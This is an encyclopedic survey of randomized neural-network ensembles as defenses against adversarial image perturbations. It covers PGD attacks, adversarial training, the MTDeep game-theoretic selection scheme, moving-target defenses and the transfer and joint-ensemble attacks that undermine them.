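# Randomized neural-network ensembles against adversarial examples, and the attacks that defeated them

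## Adversarial examples and the idea of answering with a randomly chosen network

A randomized ensemble is a set of neural networks from which a system draws one at random to answer each query. Researchers proposed it as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker has to prepare the input before the draw, without knowing which network will process it. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, noted that published findings conflict on how much this helps. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, reported that stronger attacks had broken the leading defense of this kind.

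### Small changes and the attack budget

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though the changes were hard to see. Random noise was far less effective. One network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Some perturbations made against one network also fooled another trained on different images, which is important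 for ensembles.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such a tiny change can have a large effect. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ input values, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction its weight points, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. No single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total shift grows with the number of values, and an image has thousands. Random noise has much less effect because it pushes some terms up and others down, so it mostly cancels. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

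The attack budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change to the image, which papers call the perturbation and write as $\delta$. Two common measures of size are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the original steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the standard settings, which are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger pictures of ImageNet. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture changes each by only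 about 2.3 steps, but the attacker can instead make larger changes to a few pixels.

Real attackers don't have to keep to such limits. A malware author needs the program to keep working but doesn't care how many bytes change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this but defend the limits because a claim of robustness that specifies them is precise enough to refute. They also think a model that fails within these small limits will almost certainly fail against attackers who aren't bound by them.

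### Attacking a network and training it to resist

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. For a network with parameters $\theta$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, one step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \gamma\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

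The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's magnitude, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted perturbations around the original image. The attacker repeats this step, often starting from a random point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients would not do much better. They then put the attack inside the training process, as the inner half of a min-max problem:

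$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimum is ordinary learning, except that the network learns from the perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation because it used a one-step attack. It cut a digit classifier's error on inputs perturbed by that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD when larger perturbations were allowed.

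Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The attack must be stated because the result depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is.

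Accuracy under attack has risen a good deal since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks: two improved forms of PGD, the boundary-seeking attack FAB, and Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). According to Bunzel, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard gets 75.28% of pictures right under attack at 8/255. It gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, almost six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%.

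### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole defense, including every parameter. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters and may have only query access, which means being able to send inputs and read the outputs. A transfer attacker prepares a perturbation on a substitute network and hopes it also works on the target.

These differences affect accuracy a lot. Under seven steps of PGD, Mądry and colleagues' network was 50.0% accurate against a white-box attacker, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained without adversarial examples.

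Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that papers used the terms inconsistently. They proposed that any convincing evaluation should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Some researchers had claimed only that their defenses were secure against people who did not know a defense existed. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, dismissed such claims as useless, since even a black-box attacker may know which defense is running and lack only its exact parameters.

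This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the method and that only something small, like a key, is secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that the attacker cannot extract it through queries. A random vector added permanently to a model's outputs fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Randomness drawn fresh at every query is acceptable, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. A white-box attacker on a randomized ensemble therefore knows every network and the selection probabilities, but not which network will be drawn.

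An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues call this the most important part of any defense paper, since an off-the-shelf attack has been tuned only on older defenses and may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues that used adaptive attacks to get around thirteen published defenses. Against a defense that makes random choices, one natural adaptation is to optimize the average loss over those choices, a method called expectation over transformation.

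### One draw per query

Take $M$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ that sum to one. The randomized ensemble $f_\alpha$ answers a query $x$ with $f_i(x)$, where $i$ comes up with probability $\alpha_i$ in a new draw for each query. Some papers call this a mixture of classifiers. A deterministic ensemble runs all $M$ networks on every query and combines the scores $\tilde f_i(x)_c$ that they give to each class $c$:

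$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tilde f_i(x)_c .$$

Both kinds of ensemble must keep all $M$ networks in memory, but the randomized one does a fraction of the arithmetic. For four copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, Dbouk and Shanbhag count 81 million operations per query with a random draw and 324 million with the deterministic ensemble. This saving is a large part of the randomized ensemble's appeal on cheap hardware.

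A deterministic ensemble always gives the same answer to the same picture, while a randomized ensemble may give different answers. The mistakes of a deterministic ensemble's members can cancel, so the ensemble can be more accurate than any of them. A randomized ensemble's error on unaltered inputs is exactly the weighted average of its members' errors, so it is never more accurate than its best member on those inputs, and any advantage has to come from inputs under attack.

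Adversarial risk measures performance on those inputs. For a randomized ensemble it is

$$\eta(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when network $i$ gets the perturbed input wrong and 0 otherwise. The order of events is in the order of the symbols. The maximum over $\delta$ stands outside the sum over networks, so the attacker commits to one perturbation first and the defender draws afterwards. The attacker's best choice is the perturbation that fools the networks with the largest total probability.

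If the attacker could see the draw first, the maximum would move inside the sum, and the risk would become $\sum_i \alpha_i \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the adversarial risk of network $i$ on its own. This is a weighted average of the members' risks, so a defender could always do at least as well by running the best member alone. The random draw therefore helps only if the attacker must act before it.

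A simple example with two networks shows when choosing at random helps. Suppose the input is 0 and the attacker can shift it by up to 1 in either direction. Suppose also that $f_1$ gives wrong answers at 0.6 and above, and $f_2$ at −0.6 and below. The attacker can always fool either network alone, but if each is equally likely to be used, the attacker has to choose which one to target and succeeds half the time. If $f_2$ instead gives wrong answers at 0.8 and above, a shift of 0.9 fools both networks, so choosing between them at random doesn't help.

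Dbouk and Shanbhag show that for two networks every input falls into one of five cases:

| What the attacker can do within the budget | Highest chance of a wrong answer | With an even draw |
|---|---|---|
| Fool each network, but never both with one perturbation | $\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ | 1/2 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 1 | 1 |
| Fool only $f_1$ | $\alpha_1$ | 1/2 |
| Fool only $f_2$ | $\alpha_2$ | 1/2 |
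| Fool neither | 0 | 0 |

In the third and fourth rows, choosing a network at random can help the attacker. If $f_2$ alone would have handled an input safely, adding $f_1$ raises the attacker's chance of success from zero to one half. An ensemble benefits from the random choice only if it has enough inputs of the first kind to offset these.

### Spam filters and moving targets

The idea is older than the deep-learning work on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) studied a filter that hides its exact decision boundary by choosing it at random, as Barreno and colleagues had suggested two years earlier. The paper treated filtering as a game in which the attacker gains when a malicious message gets through and loses something for each modification.

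In their worked example, an attacker gains 5 if a message gets through the filter, but loses 3 by modifying it to evade the first of two boundaries, or 6 by modifying it to evade the second. An attacker who knows that the filter is using the first boundary makes the first modification and nets 2. If the filter is equally likely to use either boundary, the first modification works half the time and nets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 on average, while the second always works and nets 5 − 6 = −1. The attacker therefore does best to leave the message unmodified, and the filter catches it.

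In the setting of adversarial risk, by contrast, an attacker incurs no penalty for any perturbation within the budget, so one with even odds of success would still attack. Part of the benefit that Biggio and colleagues found comes from deterrence, which disappears in this setting.

Their experiment used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They computed 100 sets of weights for the rules, chose among them with equal probability, and assumed that the attacker knew all 100. With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. Under attack, it missed 19.55% when the attacker knew which set was in use and 11.21% when the attacker did not. Hiding the choice of weights prevented a little under half of the increase in missed spam. They simulated the attack by letting the attacker lower any rule's score, with a penalty equal to the reduction, and did not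 rewrite actual emails.

Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues (2016) later developed the same idea, hiding information about the classifier through randomization, in a game-theoretic setting. The idea is still in use. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) answer each query with a random subset of small classifiers, to defend against a black-box attacker who sees only the predicted labels. They measure the defense's success by how many queries the attacker needs. It is debatable whether this counts as robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. The delay is more useful for a fraud detector that monitors for repeated probing than for an image classifier that an attacker can study offline.

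Computer security has its own version, moving-target defense, which keeps changing the system that an attacker faces. In *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) compare it to the shell game, in which an operator shuffles three cups until the player loses track of the pea. They trace it to the fault-tolerance research of the 1970s, including n-version programming, where separate teams write the same program independently. They date its rise as a research field to 2009, when a US federal research programme took it up. Defenders assume that perfect security is out of reach and try to make attacks harder and less certain. In an expert survey the paper describes, randomizing memory layouts and randomizing instruction sets were among the techniques rated best on cost and effectiveness.

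Changing a program's memory layout is a useful defense because an exploit that relies on a fixed address usually fails once the address changes. MTDeep applied this idea, known as moving-target defense, to deep networks. It depended on an input built to fool one network failing on the others, but Szegedy and colleagues had already found that separately trained networks often make mistakes on the same adversarial examples.

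## Choosing the selection probabilities as a game

MTDeep (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) keeps a small set of networks, three or six in its main experiments, and randomly picks one to classify each image. Sengupta and colleagues argued against equal probabilities because they would use the weakest network as often as the strongest. They instead derived the probabilities from a game between the defender and the people who submit images. They revised the preprint in September 2017 and again in August 2019, and the later version has more attacks and datasets but the same game.

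### Players, payoffs and the order of moves

The defender chooses a network, and the other player is a user, who may be legitimate or malicious. A legitimate user's only move is to submit an ordinary image. A malicious user picks from a list of attacks, each targeting one particular network. A typical attack is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, computed on that network's gradients. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the networks and can compute every attack on the list.

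All payoffs are percentages. If a legitimate user's image goes to network $i$, both players receive $a_i$, the network's accuracy on unaltered images. If a malicious user chooses attack $u$ and the defender randomly draws network $i$, the attacker receives the fooling rate $e_{i,u}$, the share of test images that the network gets wrong under that attack. The defender receives the remainder, $100-e_{i,u}$. The game is Bayesian because the defender can't tell which type of user sent an image and knows only the probability $\lambda$ that the sender is malicious.

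The defender moves first by deploying the system with fixed selection probabilities. The attacker can estimate these by watching or probing the system for long enough, and then chooses the attack that does best against them. MTDeep's attacker is therefore a white-box attacker. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

Slides that Sengupta and colleagues prepared for the paper include a version of the game with two networks. An attack made against the first network fools it 80% of the time and the second network 55% of the time. An attack made against the second network fools the first 60% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If the defender always uses the first network, the attacker can therefore succeed 80% of the time. If the defender instead uses it with probability $p$, the two attacks succeed $55+25p$ and $90-30p$ percent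 of the time. Raising $p$ increases the first rate and lowers the second, so the attacker's best success rate is lowest where the two are equal. This happens at $p = 7/11$, or about 0.64, where both attacks succeed 70.9% of the time. Choosing each network half the time would let the attacker succeed 75% of the time. Poorly chosen probabilities can be slightly worse than always using the first network. For example, at $p=0.3$ the second attack succeeds 81% of the time.

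### The optimization program

With more networks and attacks, a solver has to find the balance. Sengupta and colleagues used a program that Paruchuri and colleagues had published in 2008 for security games. Write $\alpha_i$ for the selection probabilities, and let $q_u$ equal 1 for the attack that the attacker chooses and 0 for the others. The program is

$$\max_{\alpha,\,q,\,v}\;\sum_i \alpha_i\Big[\lambda\sum_u (100-e_{i,u})\,q_u+(1-\lambda)\,a_i\Big]$$

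subject to

$$\sum_i\alpha_i=1,\quad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_u q_u=1,\quad q_u\in\{0,1\},$$

$$0\;\le\; v-\sum_i\alpha_i e_{i,u}\;\le\;(1-q_u)\,B\quad\text{for every attack } u.$$

The objective is the defender's expected accuracy, averaged over the two types of user. The last line makes the attacker choose the best available attack. Its left half requires $v$ to be at least as large as every attack's success rate against the mix. Its right half, in which $B$ is a very large number, has no effect on attacks the attacker doesn't choose. For the chosen attack it reduces to zero, so that attack's success rate must equal $v$, and no other attack on the list can do better. Restricting the attacker to a single attack doesn't weaken the attacker, because some single attack always does as well as any mixture.

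The program multiplies $\alpha_i$ by $q_u$ and requires $q_u$ to be a whole number, so it is a mixed-integer quadratic program. Because the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss in this game, it can be rewritten as an equivalent linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly. The defender maximizes $\lambda(100-v)+(1-\lambda)\sum_i\alpha_i a_i$, subject only to the conditions that the $\alpha_i$ are probabilities and that $\sum_i \alpha_i e_{i,u}\le v$ for every attack.

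If $\lambda$ is 0, the best strategy is to use the most accurate network every time. As $\lambda$ rises, probability shifts to other networks, and at $\lambda=1$ only accuracy under attack matters. A defender has to guess $\lambda$, but the guess doesn't have to be very accurate. In his dissertation, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings* (2020), Sengupta varied the true value by up to 50% either way and found that the chosen mix stayed within three percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

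### Three digit classifiers

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Sengupta and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over the image, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every unit to all units in the next layer, and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which reads the image as a sequence. They computed the one-step attack against each network with a budget of 0.3, then tested every network on all three sets of perturbed images. The top three rows below show the fooling rates they reported, in percent, and the bottom two are calculated from those rates.

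| Who answers | Attack on the CNN | Attack on the MLP | Attack on the HRNN | Attacker's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 | 88.37 |
| MLP | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 | 98.04 |
| HRNN | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 | 90.35 |
| Even draw | 72.09 | 75.47 | 59.20 | 75.47 |
| MTDeep's mix | 70.84 | 70.84 | 70.80 | 70.84 |

The best single network is the CNN, which the attacker can fool 88% of the time. If the defender instead picks each of the three networks with equal probability, the attacker does best with the perturbations made for the MLP, which succeed $(52.46+98.04+75.92)/3=75.47$ percent of the time, which the paper rounds to about 76%.

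MTDeep's mix at $\lambda=1$ gives the CNN a probability of 0.274, the MLP 0.061 and the HRNN 0.665. The three attacks then succeed at these rates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{on the CNN:}\quad & 0.274(88.37)+0.061(63.63)+0.665(64.28)\approx 70.8\\
\text{on the MLP:}\quad & 0.274(52.46)+0.061(98.04)+0.665(75.92)\approx 70.8\\
\text{on the HRNN:}\quad & 0.274(25.35)+0.061(61.90)+0.665(90.35)\approx 70.8
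\end{aligned}$$

The attacker has no reason to prefer any of them. The MLP has a low selection probability because the other two networks make it nearly redundant. The HRNN resists the attack on the CNN almost as well as the MLP does, and the CNN resists the attack on the HRNN far better than the MLP does.

No other mix can do better against this list. The attacker can also choose at random, using the attack on the CNN about 63% of the time, the one on the MLP 22% and the one on the HRNN 15%. Averaging each row of the table with those weights gives close to 70.8% for all three networks, so the attacker can secure that rate whichever network is selected.

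The mix is nearly as accurate as the CNN on ordinary digits, at 98.8% compared with 99.1%. But it still performs poorly on perturbed digits, getting 71% of them wrong, and Sengupta and colleagues did not present MTDeep as a defense to use alone on such networks. Most of the improvement comes from choosing a network at random. Replacing the CNN with an equal-probability draw lowers the attacker's best rate by 12.9 points, and optimizing the probabilities lowers it by another 4.6.

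### ImageNet and differential immunity

For ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues used six networks that other groups had trained. Computing a separate perturbation for each of 50,000 large pictures would have taken too long, so they attacked with universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools its target network on most images. At $\lambda=1$ the best mix gives CaffeNet a probability of 0.171, GoogLeNet 0.241, VGG-19 0.401 and ResNet-152 0.187, and leaves out VGG-F and VGG-16.

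This mix classifies about 42% of the perturbed pictures correctly under the attacker's best choice. Alone, four of the networks get between 16% and 22% right, and VGG-F and CaffeNet get only 6% to 7%. Choosing among all six with equal probability would give 35.4%, based on the payoffs in the paper. The mix loses more accuracy on unaltered pictures than it did with the digits, classifying about 91.7% correctly compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152 alone.

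To measure how poorly perturbations carry over from one network to the others, Sengupta and colleagues introduced a score that they named differential immunity:

$$\delta=\min_u\frac{\max_i e_{i,u}-\min_i e_{i,u}+1}{\max_i e_{i,u}+1}.$$

For each attack, the fraction compares its highest and lowest fooling rates across the networks. The value is near 1 when the gap is large and near 0 when the rates are similar. The ensemble's score is the lowest of these values. The added ones prevent division by zero and, when attacks fool every network equally often, give a strong attack a lower value than a weak one. In the MNIST experiment, the attack on the CNN gives the lowest value, $(88.37-63.63+1)/(88.37+1)=0.29$. Sengupta and colleagues report 0.34 for ImageNet, but their printed fooling rates give about 0.40.

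Differential immunity is a rough guide, since it ignores every network between the two extremes. Suppose there are three networks and three attacks, and each attack spares a different network but always fools the other two. Differential immunity is then 1, its maximum, but the attacker can still succeed at least two-thirds of the time against any mix. If each attack fooled only its own target, immunity would also be 1, but choosing each network with equal probability would limit the attacker's success rate to one-third.

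### Networks with adversarial training

Sengupta and colleagues also applied MTDeep to three MNIST networks that they had trained on one-step perturbations. They added a slower and stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner to the list. The fooling rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Network | One-step on the CNN | One-step on the MLP | One-step on the HRNN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.0 |
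| MLP | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.8 | 10.0 |
| HRNN | 4.1 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 40.0 |

The paper's text reports an error of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the CNN alone when every image is adversarial. The 24% cannot be right for the optimal mix, because the program could put all the probability on the CNN and get 20%. It looks like the result of choosing each network with equal probability, in which case the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds at a rate of $(20+10+40)/3=23.3\%$.

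The best mix uses only the CNN and the MLP. If the CNN has probability $p$, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds $10+10p$ percent of the time and the one-step attack on the HRNN succeeds $36.8-34.4p$ percent of the time. The two rates are equal at $p\approx0.60$, where both are about 16%. This calculation agrees with the slides, in which MTDeep is four points more accurate than the adversarially trained networks.

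Even the four points are uncertain, because the Carlini–Wagner column comes from only 20 test images. The attack fooled the CNN on four of them and the MLP on two. If it had fooled the MLP on four as well, mixing would have gained nothing over using the CNN every time.

### The published version

Sengupta, Kambhampati and Chakraborti (2019) presented *MTDeep* at GameSec, a conference on game theory in security. This version adds Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and two more attacks, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool pushes an image across the nearest boundary between classes. This version also replaces the earlier test of adversarially trained networks with one of ensemble adversarial training, which trains each network partly on perturbations made against other networks. Sengupta prints the full payoffs in his dissertation, and the even-draw figures below are derived from them.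 All accuracies are percentages under the attacker's best choice from the list.

| Ensemble | Best single network | Even draw | MTDeep | Differential immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 22.2 | 35.4 | about 42 | 0.34 |
| MNIST with ensemble adversarial training | 4.4 | 51.3 | 54.7 | 0.78 |

The gain of 50 points in the last row is by far the largest, but only 3.4 of them come from choosing the probabilities well. The rest come from how poorly the attacks transferred between networks. PGD computed on the MLP reduced that network's accuracy to zero, but the CNN classified 72% of the same images correctly and the HRNN 82%. Sengupta and colleagues could not explain why this kind of training made PGD and DeepFool transfer less. The PGD attacks determine the 54.7% figure, and each was tested on 100 images.

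On the ordinary MNIST networks, the mix classified about 24% of images correctly under the one-step attack on the CNN and about 44% under PGD on the CNN. PGD was stronger against the CNN itself, which it fooled every time, but its perturbations worked less well on the other two networks. Adding a stronger attack on single networks to the list was therefore not a demanding test of the mix.

### Attacks outside the table

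Sengupta and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot raise the error by choosing cleverly among the known attacks. This is true in the game they define, but the game leaves out two things a real attacker can do.

An attacker can choose a different attack for each image, but the attacker in the game must pick one for the whole test set, and each payoff is an average over that set. Suppose one attack works only on half of the images and another works only on the other half. In the game, each succeeds 50% of the time, while an attacker who looks at the image first can succeed every time. Adversarial risk takes the maximum separately for each input, so MTDeep's figure is only a lower bound on that risk.

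The other is to make a perturbation against several networks at once. Each attack in the MNIST table targets one network, and its success on the others is incidental. Add a hypothetical fourth attack, optimized against all three together, that fools each of them 85% of the time. Its success rate against any mix is

$$0.85\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3)=0.85,$$

so no choice of probabilities can reduce the attacker's best rate below 85%. MTDeep's advantage over the CNN alone shrinks from 17.5 points to 3.4, and an even draw does just as well as the optimized mix. Differential immunity falls to $1/86$, or about 0.01. If the joint attack reached 88.4%, the rate at which the attacker can fool the CNN, the whole advantage would disappear.

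Some perturbations made against one network also fooled the other two. Sengupta counted how many of the three MNIST networks classified each perturbed digit correctly. Under the one-step attack on the CNN, all three were wrong on 4,788 of the 10,000 images, so selection probabilities make no difference to those images. Exactly one network was right on 3,641 images, two on 1,449, and all three on 118.

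On the same counts, a random draw can beat a majority vote. The vote needs at least two correct networks, so it gets 1,567 images right. An even draw also has a one-in-three chance on the images that only one network classifies correctly, which brings its expected total to about 2,300. But this attacker targeted only the CNN, and one who knew about the vote could attack it directly.

Sengupta and colleagues tested one attack from outside the list. They trained a substitute network on MTDeep's outputs, made perturbations against the substitute and sent them to MTDeep, which classified about 32% correctly. This attack was weaker than those on the list, which had reduced accuracy to 24%, so the optimal mix did not change. The researchers acknowledge in the slides that the game can't include attacks invented after the system is deployed. Sengupta proposes adding each new attack to the table and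 solving the game again, or retraining the networks on it, but leaves open whether this cycle ever converges.

### Systems that renewed their networks

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, objected that MTDeep has only a few networks, all known to the attacker, so one perturbation might mislead all of them. Cho and colleagues divide the design of any moving-target defense into what to move, when to move it and how. MTDeep changes which network classifies the input, does so at every query, and uses the solution of a game to set the selection probabilities. Most later designs changed the networks themselves.

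Song and colleagues considered products such as driver-assistance cameras, where a manufacturer installs the same network in every unit and an attacker can extract it from any of them. In their design, each device makes its own networks after the sale by adding random noise to the factory network's parameters and retraining it. This takes as little as a quarter of the training needed from scratch. A small computing board made 20 networks for reading road signs in about 45 minutes. A car could make new networks while charging overnight and replace the oldest ones each time.

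When the camera captures a sign, the device runs these networks one after another and reports the majority answer. It stops early once the answers agree clearly enough, which makes classification up to five times faster. If the answers differ too much, the device treats the image as an attack and can ask the driver. Unlike MTDeep, the ensemble is deterministic, and its security comes from keeping the networks secret.

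The design works only if perturbations made on the factory network fail on the new ones. Song and colleagues tested this with new networks trained from scratch. The perturbations fooled a new network 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on road signs. In a test with 20 new networks, the networks disagreed on 51% of the perturbed images. All 20 classified 99.5% of the rest correctly.

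Those rates are for an attacker who makes the smallest change that fools the factory network. Song and colleagues also found that larger changes carried over to a new network more often. They call the new networks only a "quasi-secret" because they assume that the attacker has the factory network and its training data and knows the retraining method. Such an attacker could produce similar networks and build one perturbation against many of them.

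*A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) also uses a game, in which the defender switches among learning algorithms. It reports reasonable accuracy even when attacking doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff and attacks can reduce a single classifier's accuracy to zero.

Amich and Eshete (2021) designed *Morphence* to stop attackers from repeatedly probing a fixed model. It generates a pool of models from one base model, with enough randomness to make them differ, and uses the pool to answer queries. After a set number of queries, it switches to a new pool prepared in advance. What an attacker learns from one pool may then be of little use against the next, provided that perturbations do not transfer between models with the same base.

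For each input, *HybridMTD* (2025) randomly selects several models from a varied pool and returns their majority answer. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that fools most of whichever models are selected. The method uses no adversarial training and leaves the models unchanged. Its tests covered images, text, tabular data and medical signals.

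## Perturbations that fool several networks at once

MTDeep's advantage depended on the attacker designing each perturbation against a single network. An attacker who designs a perturbation against several networks at once could remove that advantage if the networks share weaknesses. Networks trained for the same task usually do, even when they have different architectures and different random initial weights.

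### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

Networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to pick up the same features, because only some features of the data predict the label. They also have to separate the same classes, so their decision boundaries often run close together around a given picture, and a change that moves the picture across one network's boundary is likely to move it across another's. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued in 2014 that if networks behave almost linearly, those trained on the same data should resemble the same linear classifier, with weights that point in similar directions.

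The angle between two networks' gradients gives a rough measure of this. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two losses at the same picture, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ who moves along $g_1$ raises the first network's loss by about $\varepsilon\|g_1\|$ and the second network's loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_2\|\cos\theta .$$

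If the gradients were unrelated, their cosine similarity would be close to zero. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, reported cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.97 for attacks on a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, two image networks with different architectures. The similarities were high with and without adversarial training, and the researchers concluded that shared gradients are the main reason perturbations transfer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each experiment used only one picture. The cosines also compare whole perturbations, built up over several steps, from attacks that drew on both networks, and such perturbations would be somewhat alike anyway.

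Adversarial training seems to make the shared weaknesses easier to exploit. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. They made perturbations on eight of these networks and tested them on sixteen larger ones. Adversarially trained targets were 48.1% accurate against perturbations from standard networks, but only 13.2% accurate against perturbations from adversarially trained networks. For standard targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%. Awad and colleagues think the reason is that adversarial training leads networks to rely on whole objects. For a picture of an ostrich, their adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and background. Other networks are more likely to use the head and legs too.

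The absolute figures are little evidence of robustness at ordinary budgets. The test allowed changes of 16/255, eight times the training budget, and PGD aimed directly at the adversarially trained networks had already reduced each to below 13% accuracy at 5/255. The comparison between sources is more reliable because the targets are the same. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern at 8/255, where perturbations from an adversarially trained copy lowered accuracy far more than those from a standard copy.

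### Attacks made on several networks together

An attacker who has several networks doesn't need to rely on accidental transfer. In a method that Liu and colleagues introduced, the attacker averages the probabilities that the networks assign to each class and takes gradient steps that increase the loss of this average. Later versions average the networks' raw scores or their losses. With losses, the attacker's problem is

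$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,L_i(x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight given to network $i$.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures each network got wrong. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and the other four are convolutional networks. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the expected error rate when one of the four convolutional networks is picked at random with equal probability.

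| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Even draw of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 46.9 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 62.2 |
| Momentum, on all four together | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 32.2 | 65.3 | 99.7 |
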